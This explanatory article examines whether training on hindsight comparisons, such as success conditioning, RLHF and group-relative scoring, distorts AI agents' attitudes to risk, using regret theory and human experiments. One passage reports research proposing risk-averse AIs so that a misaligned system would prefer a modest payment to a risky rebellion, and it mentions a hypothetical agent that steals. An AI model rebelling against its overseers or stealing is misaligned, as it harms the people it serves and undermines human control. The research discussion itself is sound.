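# Can training on hindsight comparisons distort AI agents' attitudes to risk?

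## What are hindsight comparisons, and when is an attitude to risk distorted?

A hindsight comparison is a training or feedback signal that scores a choice after its outcome is known, by comparing that outcome with what a rejected option would have yielded, another goal, a better run, or a rival answer. Suppose an AI agent can either take a sure 10 points or place a bet that yields 60 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. If the agent bets and wins, and its developers train it on that run, it becomes more likely to bet next time. But the bet was a poor choice, because ten such bets yield 60 points on average, while taking the sure points ten times yields 100.

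Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by letting it act and strengthening whatever behaviour earned a high score, called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in every situation the agent might meet. An environment is stochastic when the same action in the same situation can have different outcomes, as with the bet. Writing text is not stochastic in this sense because, as Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, each token (a word or piece of a word) is added to the end of the text so far. The only chance is in which token the model picks. The environment becomes stochastic when, for example, the model calls an unreliable tool or places an order in a market.

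Ordinary RL constantly trains on lucky wins, and a single one does no lasting harm by itself. Over many runs, RL also trains on the lost bets and the safe choices, weighting each by its reward, so the policy comes to favor the sure 10. Hindsight comparisons can distort the agent's attitude to risk when they leave out the losses or weight a win by something other than its size.

### Expected value, utility and attitudes to risk

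The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For the bet above it is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 0 = 6. Expected utility replaces each payoff xᵢ with its utility u(xᵢ), a number for how much the chooser values that outcome, and takes the same weighted average: EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ). The shape of u determines the chooser's attitude to risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an expected-utility maximiser is risk-averse in money when each extra dollar adds less utility than the last (a concave curve), and risk-seeking when each adds more (a convex curve).

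A coin flip that pays $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works through a risk-averse agent with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−0.01x). For that agent, the flip has an expected utility of −0.684, about the same as a certain $38, so it accepts a sure $40 instead and gives up $10 of expected value. An agent with u(x) = x² is risk-seeking. It prefers the flip, with an expected utility of 5,000, to a sure $70, with a utility of 4,900. A risk-neutral agent ranks options by expected value alone, so it prefers a sure payment to the flip only when the payment is more than $50.

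An agent's risk attitude is how far its choices between gambles depart from ranking them by expected value. Different motives can lead to the same choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One of them cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it just as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Philosophers disagree about whether expected utility can adequately explain the second drinker's preference, but an agent's choices are enough to start measuring how training has changed its risk attitude.

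### Regret over outcomes and regret over decisions

A choice can go wrong in two senses, and hindsight runs them together. Outcome regret is the amount by which the obtained outcome falls short of what the rejected option would have paid in the same circumstances. Decision regret is the amount by which the expected value of the choice falls short of that of the best available choice, whatever luck followed. In the opening case they come apart in every row but the last:

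| Choice | The bet's luck | Points obtained | Points from the rejected option | Outcome regret | Decision regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | wins | 60 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Bet | loses | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Sure 10 | would have won | 10 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Sure 10 | would have lost | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that chose correctly has the largest outcome regret in the table. Without chance, the disagreement would disappear, because each option would yield exactly its expected value.

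Human regret seems to have both ingredients. Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002), in *Regret in Decision Making*, proposed that it has two core components, a comparative evaluation of the outcome and a feeling of self-blame for having made a poor choice. Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction with slightly different definitions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, start with a measure that subtracts the realised result from the expected value of the best choice. A won bet then scores 10 − 60 = −50, which is less regret than the 0 for taking the sure 10. They then remove the effect of luck, which leaves 10 − 6 = 4 for the bet however it turns out. This corrected measure is decision regret. The uncorrected one is close to outcome regret, but it ignores what the rejected option would actually have paid, so an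 agent that took the sure 10 scores 0 even when the bet would have won. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in a footnote to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that "regret" has a third meaning in learning theory, the shortfall that an algorithm accumulates over its whole course of learning.

Outcome regret also requires information that a chooser may not have. Under partial feedback, the chooser sees only the outcome of the chosen option, while under complete feedback the chooser also sees the outcome of the rejected option. A racetrack gives complete feedback even to people who didn't bet. Zeelenberg (1999), in *The use of crying over spilled milk*, describes a racegoer who turns down an expert friend's tip to put $10 on a horse at 50 to 1, and then watches the horse win. It may be sensible to follow the friend's advice next time, but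 the regret may also lead the racegoer to bet more than usual and lose money in the long run.

AI agents mostly work under partial feedback, because an agent that calls one tool does not learn how another would have done. Simulators can supply the missing outcome. Running the same task several times gives something between partial and full feedback, because it shows the results of other attempts, but chance affects each attempt separately.

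### Four families of training signal

Hindsight relabelling compares a run with a goal other than the one the agent was given. If an agent is sent to one place but ends up in another, the method stores the run as a success at reaching the second place. This makes failed runs useful for training, though the stored record may not show whether the agent reached that place by skill or by chance.

In success conditioning, developers keep the runs that ended well and train the agent to imitate the actions in them. Russo lists several names for it, including rejection sampling followed by fine-tuning, in which developers sample many answers from a model and train it on the good ones. The agent copies the actions in the successful runs, but in Russo's words it "cannot re-create the luck".

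A third kind of signal comes from judges, human or machine, who compare two pieces of behaviour after the outcomes are known. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to such comparisons. They usually assume that people prefer the piece of behaviour that collected more reward. Knox and colleagues object that this assumption can favour bad actions with lucky outcomes, "like buying a lottery ticket".

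Group-relative training samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the others. The best-known version is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) describes it as normalising the reward within the group. Some newer methods add a second comparison. *UniOPSD* (2026) pairs a failed run with the first successful run from its group. A frozen copy of the model rates the failed run's actions after reading the successful run's actions.

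*Prospective Hindsight* identifies a weakness in GRPO and in training that uses hindsight feedback of the kind *UniOPSD* adds. The update depends only on information that became available after the action, so it treats two runs with the same result the same, whatever the agent believed when it acted. An agent that bet knowing the one-in-ten odds and an agent that thought it could not lose would learn the same thing from winning. The signal therefore contains no direct measure of decision quality, though the resulting policy may still be sound because luck can average out over many runs.

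### When a risk attitude counts as distorted

An agent's attitude to risk is distorted when the attitude it learns differs from the one its designers' stated objective implies. If the objective is to maximise expected points, an agent that takes the opening bet is too willing to gamble, and one that turns down a one-in-ten chance of 200 points for a sure 10 is too cautious.

Risk aversion is not in itself an error, because designers may want it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, treats the choice of risk attitude as a neglected part of alignment. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill argue for making AI systems risk-averse about money and computing power, so that a system with bad goals would prefer a modest, likely payment to a risky rebellion. Their example agent has the same curve as the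 one that values the coin flip at $38. It would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Thornley and MacAskill admit that this preference looks a little silly, but if designers had asked for it and the agent learned it from them, its attitude to risk would not be distorted.

Training can still overshoot such a target and make an agent too cautious. Thornley and MacAskill describe an agent so cautious that it steals for a 99% chance of $10 when it could cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Dhoot and colleagues, who trained four language models towards this kind of risk aversion, therefore tested separately for over-caution. One of the models, Gemma-4-31B, was too cautious on every test item close to the point where the intended agent would be indifferent.

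The designers' objective is also the right standard because an AI agent usually acts on somebody else's behalf. It can be reasonable for a person to choose in a way that avoids regret, because regret is painful. Zeelenberg accepts this when people predict their regret accurately and choose for themselves, but also reports Hershey and Baron's argument that people who decide for others should ignore their own regrets.

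### Three routes to a distorted choice

An agent that keeps taking the opening bet may estimate that the bet wins one time in five. At those odds, the bet would be worth 12 points and taking it would be correct. Or the agent may have the odds right but be pursuing something other than average points. Or its record may be too short to contain the events that matter. These three causes can produce the same behaviour, but they need different fixes.

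Wrong beliefs about the odds arise when an agent reads too much into a chance result or learns from a record that somebody has filtered. If the agent takes a set of winning runs at face value, the bet looks like a certain 60. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested the misreading of chance directly, using lessons that language models write for their own later use. In 256 invented tasks, a scripted earlier run had used the more reliable of two tools and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that failure, and a fresh session of the same model read it alongside the full log of both tools' success rates. These sessions then picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, against 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was much smaller where the log stated that failures were independent of one another. This makes sense, because without that statement a recent failure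 might be a sign that the tool had broken. Lucky successes of the worse tool had no comparable effect.

The models tended to abandon a good option after bad luck, but did not take up a bad option after good luck. The experiment tested written memory and did not change the model's weights. Both tools cost the same and either worked or failed, so the mistake was accepting worse odds, which doesn't show a taste for risk. The readers could also see the correct odds, so they may have followed the lesson as an instruction more than they believed it.

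A changed objective is a different kind of fault, because the agent may still judge the odds correctly. Suppose developers count a run as a success if it ends with at least 50 points. The bet succeeds one time in ten and the sure 10 never does, so an agent trained for success will gamble. If the threshold is 5 points instead, the sure 10 always succeeds, so the agent will refuse even the excellent one-in-ten chance of 200. Russo warns that turning continuous scores into pass or fail in this way can speed up learning but cause misalignment with the true objective.

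The objective can also change while a learner is inferring it from people. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) compared two learners on preferences from simulated teachers. Some teachers followed cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and give small probabilities too much weight. For these teachers, the learner that assumed plain expected utility went on choosing worse actions than the learner that allowed for prospect theory. This is probably because it had to treat their attitude to risk as a difference in what they valued, which distorts the reward function it recovers.

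Too few samples of rare events can mislead an agent even when its objective is right and nobody has filtered its record. Consider a bet that pays 11 points 99 times in 100 and loses 1,000 points 1 time in 100. Its expected value is 0.89 points, far below a sure 10. But an agent that tries the bet fifty times has about a 60% chance of never seeing the loss, in which case the bet will have beaten the sure 10 on every try.

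The closest experimental evidence concerns rare actions, not rare disasters. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examined whether agents switch to another option after failures. When the researchers made switching rare in the text a model first learned from, RL did not teach the model to switch and made switching even rarer. With a rare disaster, the agent tries the action often enough and just hasn't seen the bad result. More data of the same kind would fix that, since ten thousand tries of the 11-point bet would produce about a hundred losses. But ten thousand runs scored against the 50-point bar would only reinforce the gamble.

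## How does comparison with the rejected option change the value of a gamble?

Comparison with a rejected option does not by itself distort an agent's attitude to risk, but it can when large regrets are weighted out of proportion to their size. In the choice between a sure 10 points and the one-in-ten chance of 60, outcome regret averages 9 for an agent that bets (10 points nine times in ten) and 5 for an agent that takes the sure 10 (50 points one time in ten). The difference of 4 equals the decision regret of betting, so an agent that minimized its average outcome regret would correctly take the sure 10. If the agent squares each regret before averaging, the average is 90 for betting and 250 for the sure 10, so betting looks better.

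### Regret theory

Regret theory turns this into a general rule for choosing. Bell (1982) proposed one version in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed another the same year. Both were meant to explain why people's choices between gambles depart from expected utility. Bell argued that money alone doesn't fully describe an outcome. A person who learns that another option would have paid more may feel regret as well as missing out on the money, and may give up some money in advance to avoid that feeling.

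Suppose that chance picks one of several states of the world, and that state i has probability pᵢ. In that state, option X pays xᵢ and option Y pays yᵢ. Someone who chose X gets the payoff xᵢ plus a feeling R(xᵢ − yᵢ), which is negative when Y would have paid more (regret) and positive when Y would have paid less (rejoicing, in the theory's vocabulary). Someone who chose Y gets yᵢ + R(yᵢ − xᵢ). Subtracting the second total from the first, and writing d for xᵢ − yᵢ, gives the net advantage of X in that state:

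Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d)

The chooser averages this advantage over the states and picks X over Y when

Σ pᵢ Q(xᵢ − yᵢ) > 0

Swapping the two options changes only the sign of Q, so Q(−d) = −Q(d). Loomes and Sugden applied the formula to differences in utility, but the examples here use differences in points because the designers' objective is expected points.

If regret and rejoicing are proportional to the difference in payoffs, then Q(d) = kd for some positive k, and two lines show that the chooser maximises expected value:

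Σ pᵢ Q(xᵢ − yᵢ) = k Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)

= k (Σ pᵢ xᵢ − Σ pᵢ yᵢ)

The last expression is positive exactly when X has the higher expected value, whatever the size of k. So even a chooser with very strong regrets ranks gambles correctly as long as Q is a straight line.

The proof assumes that the chooser sees both outcomes whichever option it takes. *Ignorance is bliss* (Cerrone, Feri and Neary, 2023) describes a case where this fails. Anne's local restaurant serves reliable spaghetti and unpredictable risotto. If she eats alone and orders the spaghetti, she never learns how good the risotto was, so she has nothing to regret. If she orders the risotto and it is tasteless, she knows the spaghetti would have been better.

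In the model that Cerrone and colleagues build on this story, a chooser who learns the rejected outcome loses κ units of utility for every unit by which their own outcome falls short of it. Suppose a gamble beats the sure option by g points with probability p and otherwise falls short by l points. With complete feedback, the gamble's advantage over the sure option is (1 + κ)(pg − (1 − p)l), which has the same sign as the difference in expected value. If choosing the sure option hides the gamble's result, the advantage is pg − (1 + κ)(1 − p)l. Only the losses then carry extra weight, so the chooser can be too cautious even though the penalty is proportional to the shortfall. *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (Bell, 1983) also considers cases in which nobody learns the rejected outcome.

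### Four gambles against a sure 10

With complete feedback, then, any distortion must come from the shape of Q. The two shapes that matter most below are win-counting and amplified regret. Win-counting sets Q(d) to +1 for any lead, −1 for any shortfall and 0 for a tie. Amplified regret, as defined here, squares the difference and keeps its sign, so Q(d) = sign(d) × d².

For each of the four gambles below, an agent chooses between the gamble and a sure 10 points. It takes the gamble when the gamble's score is positive. Gamble A pays 2 points more than the sure 10 with probability 0.9 and 50 points less with probability 0.1. Its win-counting score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its amplified-regret score is 0.9 × 2² − 0.1 × 50² = −246.4.

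| Gamble | Payoffs | Expected value | Correct choice | Win-counting | Amplified regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (90%) or −40 (10%) | 6.8 | Sure 10 | +0.8: takes A (wrong) | −246.4: takes the sure 10 |
| B | 150 (10%) or 8 (90%) | 22.2 | B | −0.8: takes the sure 10 (wrong) | +1,956.4: takes B |
| C | 150 (1%) or 8 (99%) | 9.42 | Sure 10 | −0.98: takes the sure 10 | +192.04: takes C (wrong) |
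| D | 12 (99%) or −100 (1%) | 10.88 | D | +0.98: takes D | −117.04: takes the sure 10 (wrong) |

Under each rule, the same agent is too willing to take some gambles and too cautious about others. The win-counting agent takes A because A usually wins, and turns down B because B usually loses, even though B is worth more than twice the sure 10. The agent with amplified regret chooses correctly on A and B but makes the opposite mistakes on C and D.

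Choosing C is like buying a lottery ticket, because the agent gives up 2 of its 10 points for a 1% chance of winning 142, which is worth 1.42 points on average. Refusing D is like buying insurance, because the agent gives up 2 points to avoid a 1% chance of losing 112, an average loss of 1.12 points. So someone with amplified regret might buy both lottery tickets and overpriced insurance. A utility curve that bends the same way throughout cannot explain both purchases, since a concave curve rules out choosing C and a convex one rules out refusing D.

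The sure payment that an agent would treat as equal to a gamble shows how much the gamble's value has changed. For the win-counting agent, this payment is the gamble's median payoff, which is 12 for A and D and 8 for B and C. Raising B's payoff of 150 to 150 million would still leave B worth 8. For the agent with amplified regret, A is worth −1, B 43.5, C about 21 and D about 1.8. This agent would turn down a sure 20 to play C, which pays less than 10 on average.

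Both rules belong to the family Q(d) = sign(d) × |d|^a. An exponent a of 0 counts wins, 1 gives expected value and 2 gives the amplified regret in the table. For a gamble with one possible gain g and one possible loss l relative to the sure payment, the agent gambles when

p / (1 − p) > (l / g)^a

The agent chooses correctly on all four gambles when a is between about 0.68 and 1.08. Below 0.68 it takes A, and below 0.52 it also refuses B. Above 1.08 it takes C, and above 1.15 it also refuses D. The upper limits are close to 1 because C and D have expected values close to 10, so even a slight bend in Q changes the choice.

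The same inequality predicts which gambles the agent accepts. If a gamble has an expected value of exactly 10, then l / g equals p / (1 − p), and an agent with a > 1 accepts it when the chance of winning is below one half and refuses it when the chance is above. An agent with a < 1 does the reverse. *Regret theory and risk attitudes* (Somasundaram and Diecidue, 2017) derived a similar prediction for people, but its experiment confirmed only the regret aversion, not the risk attitudes that should follow from it. Neither kind of agent shows any distortion on an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount, so a test that used only such coin flips would miss the problem.

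### Minimax regret

As the exponent grows, the largest difference increasingly outweighs all the others, until the probabilities no longer matter. At that limit, the agent follows minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951. Zeelenberg describes the rule as finding the largest regret each option could lead to, then choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

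| Gamble | Largest regret from gambling | Largest regret from the sure 10 | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2 | Sure 10 |
| B | 2 | 140 | B |
| C | 2 | 140 | C (wrong) |
| D | 110 | 2 | Sure 10 (wrong) |

B and C have identical rows, although one is ten times as likely to pay 150. A version of C with a one-in-a-million chance of 150 would also have the same row, and the agent would still take it. Savage's rule makes more sense when nobody knows the probabilities, since it doesn't need them, but as Zeelenberg points out, it also ignores them when they are available.

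Oddly, the rule also lets an option the agent rejects change its choice between two others. Between D and the sure 10, the agent takes the sure 10. Now add a third option that pays 300 in one of the 99 cases out of 100 where D pays 12, and loses 1,000 points in all the other cases. The agent rejects this option because its largest regret is 1,012. In the one case where it pays 300, however, the sure 10 falls 290 short and D falls 288 short. These are now the largest regrets of the two original options, and D's is smaller, so the agent switches to D.

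### Why it matters which outcomes fall together

A sure 10 pays the same in every state, so only the gamble's own odds affect the comparison. When both options are risky, a regret-sensitive chooser also has to know which payoffs occur together. Here are three options and three equally likely states:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
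| K | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| L | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

J and K offer the same payoffs with the same chances, so an agent that maximises expected value is indifferent between them. But J yields 10 points less than K in each of the first two states and 20 more in the third. Under amplified regret, J's score is (−100 − 100 + 400) / 3, or about 67, so the agent prefers J. The win-counting agent prefers K because it yields more in two of the three states.

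Suppose instead that separate rolls of a die decide what J and K pay. Then all nine combinations of payoffs are equally likely, and for each one in which J pays more, there is another in which K pays more by the same amount. Both agents are therefore indifferent between J and K. The separate rolls change how J's payoffs are paired with K's but leave the odds of each payoff the same.

The agent with amplified regret prefers J in the table strongly enough to give up points for it. If K gave 2 points more in every state (22, 32 and 12), the agent would still choose J, with a score of (−144 − 144 + 324) / 3 = 12. Yet the improved K is at least as likely as J to yield any given number of points or more, and more likely for some numbers. Ranking the options by expected value avoids this problem, because the average difference between two options equals the difference between their averages, however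 their outcomes line up across states.

The way developers collect the comparison can therefore change what an agent learns. With a curved Q, the agent could learn to prefer J if a simulator replays the same random events for both options, but learn no preference from separate attempts.

### Choices that go in a circle

The same three options show that regret-based choices can be intransitive, meaning that a chooser prefers one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Under amplified regret the agent prefers J to K, as above. K trails L by 10 in states 1 and 3 but leads by 20 in state 2, so the agent prefers K to L, with the same score of about 67. L trails J by 10 in states 2 and 3 but leads by 20 in state 1, so the agent prefers L to J. The win-counting agent's preferences form the reverse cycle, with K preferred to J, J to L and L to K.

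Each comparison makes sense by itself, but the agent measures options against a different standard each time. Against a fixed sure 10, its choices match those of an expected-utility maximiser with the utility curve Q(x − 10). If the sure payment rises to 20, the curve becomes Q(x − 20). No single curve gives J, K and L a value each, so no ranking of them fits all three comparisons.

A gentler curve would still allow circles. *Transitive regret* proves that choices based on regret and rejoicing cannot be transitive if they depart from expected utility. In the formula with payoff differences, only a straight line avoids every circle. To avoid them, Q(x − y) must equal a value for x minus a value for y, and an increasing function of the difference can do that only if it is linear. An agent that follows this formula therefore either maximises expected value or has a circle somewhere among its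 possible choices, though it may never face the three options that would reveal it.

These cycles can also occur when outcomes are independent. For example, three dice could each have three equally likely numbers: 2, 4 and 9 on the first, 1, 6 and 8 on the second, and 3, 5 and 7 on the third. All three average 5. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible combinations. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, call this kind of cycle the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. It arises even though everyone agrees that a higher number is better.

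### Fishburn's general form

Regret theory is a special case of Peter Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility theory. SSB utility gives each pair of outcomes a number φ(x, y), which measures how strongly the chooser prefers x to y, whereas expected utility gives a number to each single outcome. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) sets out the theory's two conditions. Skew-symmetry requires that φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). Bilinearity requires that φ is linear in each argument, so its value for two lotteries is the average of φ over all pairs of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The chooser prefers lottery X to lottery Y when φ(X, Y) is positive.

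Different choices of φ give the rules already described:

- If φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), the chooser maximises expected utility. If u(x) is simply x, the chooser maximises expected value.
- If φ(x, y) = Q(x − y), the chooser follows regret theory for gambles with independent outcomes.
- If φ(x, y) is +1 whenever x is better and −1 whenever y is better, the chooser counts wins.

The φ in this list averages over all pairs of outcomes, so it ignores the pairing in the table and rates J and K as equal. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) restores the pairing by applying φ separately in each state and then averaging over the states. For J and K, this again gives a score of 67.

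Win-counting is attractive because it needs no measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Brandl and Brandt reach it through voting theory. They look for a way to combine many people's preferences that meets two conditions from the economist Kenneth Arrow. The group must respect unanimous preferences, and its choice between some options must not depend on how people rank others. They also require that everybody counts equally and that people may rank the basic options in any order. Under their assumptions, this is possible only if each person compares mixtures of options by counting wins. But the group then loses all information about stakes, and the stakes are what separate A from a good bet. Some preference models for language models also use Fishburn's form, because human judgements of answers can be cyclic too.

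### Is it irrational to choose this way?

The standard objection to intransitive preferences is the money pump. Suppose the agent with amplified regret holds J. It prefers L to J, so it pays 1 point to swap. It prefers K to L, so it pays another point, and it prefers J to K, so it pays a third. It then holds J again and is 3 points poorer, whichever state occurs. The agent would pay up to about 2.4 points for each swap. Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including transitivity.

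Loomes and Sugden reply that preferences between pairs do not settle what somebody would choose from a larger set. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), they extend the theory to choices among three or more actions and show that a person with circular pairwise preferences would not keep trading around the circle forever, so nobody could bankrupt that person through repeated swaps. This might work for J, K and L if the agent compares each option with both of the others and adds up the scores. J gains 67 against K and loses 67 against L, so its total is zero, as are the totals for K and L. An agent that sees the whole set then has no reason to pay for a swap.

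Brandl and Brandt add that the pump works only because the trader never lets the agent choose from all the options and their random mixtures at once. If the agent could choose a fair three-way draw among J, K and L, the draw would score zero against each of them, and the agent would not pay for any later offer. Brandl and Brandt also cite Fishburn's objection that the argument uses money, which everyone ranks transitively, to judge intransitive preferences. Fishburn saw transitivity as a convenience. Becker and colleagues quote him as having long "ceased to understand why it should be a cornerstone" of the theory of how people ought to choose.

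These replies help if the agent can see all the options or foresee later offers. They help less if it is offered one swap at a time and compares only the two options in that swap, because it would still give up 3 points to end up with the option it started with.

A theory can give up transitivity and still keep other standard principles of choice. Fishburn (1989), in *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty*, derives the state-by-state formula from Savage's axioms for expected utility, after weakening the one that requires a consistent ordering and adding a separate dominance condition. One principle that survives is that states in which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. In the regret formula, such states contribute Q(0), which is zero.

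The other line of defence concerns what counts as an outcome. Loomes and Sugden argued in 1982 that people who feel regret and rejoicing are not irrational to take those feelings into account. Bell likewise thought that including regret could make expected utility a better guide to how people should decide, as well as a better description of how they do. On this view, getting 20 points after turning down 30 is a different outcome from getting 20 after turning down 10, because only the first brings regret. The circle through J, K and L then disappears, since J with K rejected and J with L rejected are now different options. But almost any inconsistent choice could be defended by redescribing its outcomes, so this defence is convincing only where the feeling is real and as strong as the choice implies.

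Some critics reject any appeal to feelings. The decision analyst Ronald Howard, whom Zeelenberg quotes, held that preferences should depend only on the futures a person faces, and that regret is a bad thought about futures the person might have had. Zeelenberg answers that people do not choose whether to feel regret, so only what they do about it can be rational or irrational.

If an agent's designers asked it to maximize expected points, feeling regret doesn't justify refusing D. Refusing earns 0.88 fewer points on average.

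## Do people take more risk when they expect to see what they missed?

People who already know the odds gamble more when they expect to see how things turn out, but their choices don't get any better. In the experiments that found this, participants saw every payoff and probability in advance, so they could learn little from the outcomes. If feedback changes what people choose, it is probably because they anticipate it.

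In many choices, a dislike of regret is hard to tell from a dislike of risk. As in the restaurant example, people often learn how the risky option turns out only if they choose it, so either dislike would lead them to choose the safe option.

### Keeping the rejected option out of sight

Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues (1996), in *Consequences of regret aversion*, separated the two motives. In three experiments they offered people two equally attractive gambles, one safer than the other. Everyone expected to see the outcome of the gamble they chose. The researchers also told them that one of the two gambles would reveal its outcome whatever they chose:

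| Outcome always shown | If they choose the safer gamble | If they choose the riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Safer gamble | They see only the safer gamble | They see both |
| Riskier gamble | They see both | They see only the riskier gamble |

People who want to avoid regret should choose the gamble that keeps them from learning the other gamble's result, and participants tended to do this. Zeelenberg reports that most participants chose the safer gamble when they would learn its result either way. When they would learn the riskier gamble's result either way, they chose the riskier one more often. In one of the experiments, participants also explained their choices, and both of these groups mentioned regret more than a control group that expected no feedback. Wanting to avoid regret can therefore lead people to take less risk or more, depending on which gamble's result they can avoid seeing.

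The result gives little evidence about how regret grows with the amount missed. When two gambles are equally attractive, any dislike of seeing that the rejected one did better will decide the choice, even if that dislike is exactly proportional to the amount missed. To find out whether large differences cause disproportionately more regret, an experiment has to show people both outcomes whatever they choose, or vary the size of the differences.

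Inman and Zeelenberg found the same pattern among consumers, who chose a risky alternative more often when they expected feedback on it and less often when they expected feedback on the safer one. The effect grew with the cost of switching. Thinking about regret can also lead people to choose the safe option. Zeelenberg describes an experiment by Simonson in which consumers who first considered how they would feel about a wrong decision became more likely to buy an expensive, well-known brand instead of a cheaper, less familiar one that might have been better.

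In a follow-up, *Consequences of regret aversion 2*, Zeelenberg and Beattie (1997) moved from abstract gambles to investment decisions and the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. A low offer is the risky choice because it leaves the proposer more money but is more likely to be rejected. Zeelenberg and Beattie found in both settings that expecting feedback on forgone outcomes could make people more willing to take risks.

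Their third experiment looked at regret that people had already felt. Every participant proposed a division to another player, who was actually a computer program, and then learned that the player had accepted and how much less would have been enough. Participants who had offered 10 guilders too much felt more regret than those who had offered 2 guilders too much, and they offered less to a new partner in the next round. The difference in their new offers disappeared when the analysis took regret into account. But somebody who learns that a partner would have taken 10 guilders less also has reason to expect that the next one might too. The analysis therefore cannot fully separate the effect of regret from the effect of this information.

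Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues (2000) review this work in *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies*. They list studies of lotteries, negotiations, shopping and driving that fit the idea that anticipated regret affects choices, and note that some other studies failed to find the effect.

### A test of amplified regret

If people amplify large regrets, feedback about the rejected option should make them keener on long shots and more cautious when a gain is likely. *Regret theory and risk attitudes* tested this in a laboratory. An example from the paper shows how a question can reveal the shape of somebody's regret. The three events are equally likely:

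| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Second | 45 | 25 | 50 | 40 |

The first option pays 25 and 20 less than the second in two of the events and 45 more in the other. Someone with amplified regret chooses the first, because 45² is 2,025 while 25² and 20² add up to 1,025. Someone who counts wins chooses the second. A person with no regret might also choose the first if they placed enough extra value on high payoffs such as the 70. The researchers therefore included eight questions in which the choice that fits amplified regret had the lower expected value.

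The participants were averse to regret but didn't show the predicted risk attitudes. A special liking for certainty doesn't seem to explain this. If it did, choices between two risky options should have fitted the prediction better than choices involving a sure payment, but they fitted it worse.

*Regret theory and risk attitudes* concludes that feedback polarises people's attitudes to regret rather than making everyone more averse to it. With feedback, 14 participants gave large differences less than proportional weight, compared with 3 without it. The paper puts participants' average exponent at 0.9 in both conditions, where 1 would mean weighting differences in proportion to their size. If the differences were measured in points, an agent with an exponent of 0.9 would choose correctly on all four of the gambles A to D.

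A person can be averse to regret and still want to know what the rejected option paid, and the paper also separates these two attitudes. Its "resolution premium" is positive for someone who would rather not know and negative for someone who wants to know.

### Seven experiments with the odds on the screen

*Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test, with seven experiments and 540 people. Most earlier studies had compared one group that received feedback with another that didn't. In these experiments, the same people faced the same choices with and without feedback, equally often and in random order.

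In the main design, participants chose between a sure number of points and a gamble. The gamble had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of paying 40 or 60 points, and otherwise paid nothing. The sure amount was roughly 5% above or below the gamble's expected value, and rounding widened the gap. For example, when the gamble was a 50% chance of 60 points, the sure amount was 28 or 32. For the bet from the opening example, a 10% chance of 60 points, it was 5 or 7.

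These variations produced 12 problems. Each participant faced every problem ten times in a row with feedback and ten times in a row without it, for a total of 240 choices. One randomly selected choice determined a bonus, which averaged £2.68. Any single outcome therefore had a very small chance of affecting a participant's pay, which makes the effect of feedback more striking.

Six of the experiments varied the kind of feedback, whether a screen announced it before each block of ten choices, and what the alternative to the gamble was. An odds ratio above 1 means people gambled more with feedback. For someone who gambles 40% of the time without feedback, a ratio of 2 would mean gambling about 57% of the time with it.

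| Experiment | Feedback | Announced? | Alternative to the gamble | People | Odds ratio | Shift appears at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Partial | No | Sure amount | 80 | 1.86 | Second choice |
| 2 | Partial | Yes | Sure amount | 95 | 2.06 | First choice |
| 3 | Complete | No | Sure amount | 86 | 1.42 | Third choice |
| 4 | Complete | Yes | Sure amount | 85 | 1.97 | First choice |
| 5 | Partial | Yes | Narrow coin flip | 80 | 1.93 | First choice |
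| 6 | Complete | Yes | Narrow coin flip | 84 | 1.59 | Second choice |

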